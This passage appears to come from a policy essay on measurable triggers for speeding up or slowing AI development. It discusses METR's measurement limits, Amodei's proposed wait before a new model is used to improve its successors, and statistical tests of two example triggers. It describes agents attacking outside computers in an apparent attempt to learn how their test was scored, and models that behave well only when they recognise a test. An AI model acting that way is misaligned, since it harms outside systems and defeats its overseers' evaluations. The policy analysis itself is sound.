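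A model can also exceed the range a test can measure before it reaches the threshold. METR says its estimates of how long a task AI can complete are unreliable above 16 hours with its present tasks. Suppose a law set a trigger at 64 hours. If this length doubles every four months, models would take eight months to get from 16 hours to 64. During that time, the law would depend on estimates that METR considers unreliable. The threshold should lie within the range the test can measure. If it doesn't, the rule can treat a model that the test can no longer measure as meeting the condition, much as OpenAI tightened controls because it could not rule out the Critical level.

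Finally, the most important models may be missing from the data. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released when METR published its findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump, but the unreleased models make this argument untenable. A trigger based on public models would not have fired.

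### Missiles and the speed of self-improvement

Amodei has offered SALT, the Soviet-American arms talks of the 1970s, as a precedent for limiting the speed at which AI improves itself. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, replies that satellites could count the missiles SALT capped, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from above as one where it is answering users' questions. Sinha also cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't reliably detect them from a distance.

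The history supports Sinha's point in another way. After 1963 both countries moved their testing underground. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. Competitors tend to shift to whatever the other side can't count when a limit leaves it out. An agreement that capped chips would probably push laboratories towards better methods, which satellites can't detect.

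Sinha writes that nobody has built a speedometer for AI progress. METR has since built a rough one, but it works only with access to a developer's internal information. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that there is considerable uncertainty about what the evidence means. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

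His second reason is strong, because publishing the evidence could cause the acceleration that a trigger is supposed to catch. Withholding it, however, means that a treaty partner would have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. American and Soviet officials didn't have this problem with missiles, because each side had its own satellites.

According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure for pacing development, the perplexity of pretrained models. It published how its own models' perplexity has changed over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so a falling figure means progress. Companies could report it without revealing their methods. But it covers only pretraining, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still speed up through reinforcement learning.

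### Amodei's speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) summarises pacing as safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance further.

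Under the speed limit, a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. Amodei calls this version an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

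This avoids having to measure how fast AI is improving itself. Evaluators with access to a company's records need only check when training ended and what staff used the model for in the following weeks. Other parts of the rule are easier to evade. The company judges whether a model "advances the frontier", and it could train in many steps, each too small to count. It could also exploit the safety exemption, because research on making a model follow instructions often makes it more capable too.

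The wait may also be too short to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for from pacing. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested his proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of the takeoff. A 60-day wait after every new AI model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would delay ASI by about six months, and a full year's delay would require a wait of almost six months. The figures come from a model of events that nobody has observed, but the reason the delays are small doesn't depend on that model's details.

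On the earlier estimates, four months is long enough for a thorough outside investigation of each new model, and it would use up about two months of the American lead if half of China's progress depends on following American laboratories.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit the same day, an evolving cap on how intelligent superintelligence may become. Such a cap needs a measure of ability that works far above the human level, where today's tests fail.

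Critics attacked the speed limit from both sides. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Common Dreams quotes him saying that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. His objection applies mainly to the power to extend a wait. Congress could address much of it by capping the wait's total length and listing the findings that justify an extension.

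### Two worked triggers

A trigger can serve people who want to hurry as well as people who want to slow down. The table gives an example for each group, with all five parts filled in.

| Part | Trigger to hurry | Trigger to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | China's lag in general AI capability, in months | How often groups of a company's newest agents attack computers outside their task, on an isolated copy of a network |
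| Who measures it | Epoch AI and the government's CAISI, separately | Evaluators whom a public body assigns and pays |
| Threshold | Below three months on both measures for two consecutive quarters | At least 10 of 1,000 test runs |
| Action | Chip rentals to Chinese companies need a licence, and Congress votes on a ban within 90 days | The company stops using the model to develop stronger ones and disconnects it from the internet; rivals with similar models take the test within 30 days |
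| Condition that ends it | Lag above five months on both measures for two quarters, or one year without renewal | At most three attacks in 1,000 fresh runs, or six months without a vote to extend |

### Testing the trigger to hurry

Estimates of the lag are noisy. Suppose the true lag is six months and a reading's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months. A single reading would then fall below three months about 7% of the time. The trigger needs four such readings, two from each organisation. If all four errors were independent, a false alarm would happen about once in 50,000 checks. But an organisation that misjudges a model in March will probably still misjudge it in June. If each organisation makes the same error in both its readings, and the two organisations' errors are independent of each other, the figure is about one in 220, which is still low enough for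 a licence requirement that officials can drop.

The same strictness makes the trigger miss real changes. If the true lag were two months, the first possible check would detect it only 23 to 48% of the time. The trigger is also slow. If China closed a seven-month lag at a steady rate over one year, the quarterly readings would be 5.25, 3.5, 1.75 and zero months, so the condition would first hold when China caught up. The remedy suggested by the swine flu case is to divide the action into stages. After one quarter below three months, officials would draft the licence rules and Congress would start its hearings. After the second, the rules would take effect.

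The trigger could raise a false alarm even if every measurement is accurate, because a small lag doesn't mean that China is about to overtake. It therefore starts with a temporary licence requirement and leaves the ban to a vote.

American companies could manipulate the readings most easily, by holding models back. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It may have good reason, but if every American laboratory did this, Chinese companies would appear to catch up without improving any faster than before, which would benefit laboratories that want tighter chip controls. CAISI could correct for this by testing unreleased American models confidentially. Chinese developers have the opposite incentive. Once they knew the threshold, they could keep their best models private so that the measured gap stayed safely above it.

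CAISI is part of a government that may want the trigger to go off. Epoch AI is not, but it depends on what companies publish. Requiring both to agree protects against each weakness, provided that each fixes its list of tests before the quarter begins and keeps some tasks secret.

### Testing the trigger to slow down

More test runs make a trigger more reliable. Suppose a fairly safe model attacks outside computers in 0.2% of runs. If evaluators ran 100 tests and acted on a single attack, they would halt that model 18% of the time by chance. With 1,000 runs and a threshold of 10 attacks, they would halt it about once in 20,000 times. More than 99% of the time, they would still catch a model that attacks in 2% of runs. The fairly safe model would pass the ending condition 86% of the time, while a model that attacks in 1% of runs would pass about 1% of the time.

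False alarms are more likely to come from a badly designed test than from chance. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, and agents will break out if a test rewards it. Evaluators should also run the same agents on a task where an attack gains them nothing, and count an attack only if the agents had a legitimate way to finish their work.

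Testing agents one at a time would miss the behaviour that alarmed Amodei, because most of the agents active on the shared message board joined the Hugging Face attack after it had begun. Each run therefore needs a group of agents. A thousand runs of 50 agents each would take 50,000 agents, and even that may not reproduce what 1,200 did together. A real attack on an outsider should trigger the agreed action without any test.

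The company has much more reason to manipulate this trigger than anyone has to manipulate the other one. On Gan's rough figures, falling even a month behind its rivals costs a large laboratory billions of dollars, and a six-month halt would cost several times that. The company could train the model on similar tests until it behaved well only on them, or submit a milder version than the one its staff use. The model might also recognise the test and behave well without anyone intending it. Evaluators can reduce these risks by keeping the scenarios secret, confirming from company records that they have the right model, and comparing its conduct in tests with its conduct in ordinary internal work, which embedded evaluators are well placed to do.

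Competitors would profit from a rival's halt, so they might press evaluators to find fault. Assigning evaluators by lot makes this harder, and requiring competitors to put similar models through the same test gives them a reason to want it to be fair. Officials who distrust AI couldn't prolong a halt on their own, because it ends automatically when the model passes the test, and continuing it past six months requires a vote. But the time limit means a company might wait for the halt to expire without repairing anything. Legislators could require the evaluators to publish their latest results a month before the vote, so that anyone who let the halt lapse would know how the model had behaved.
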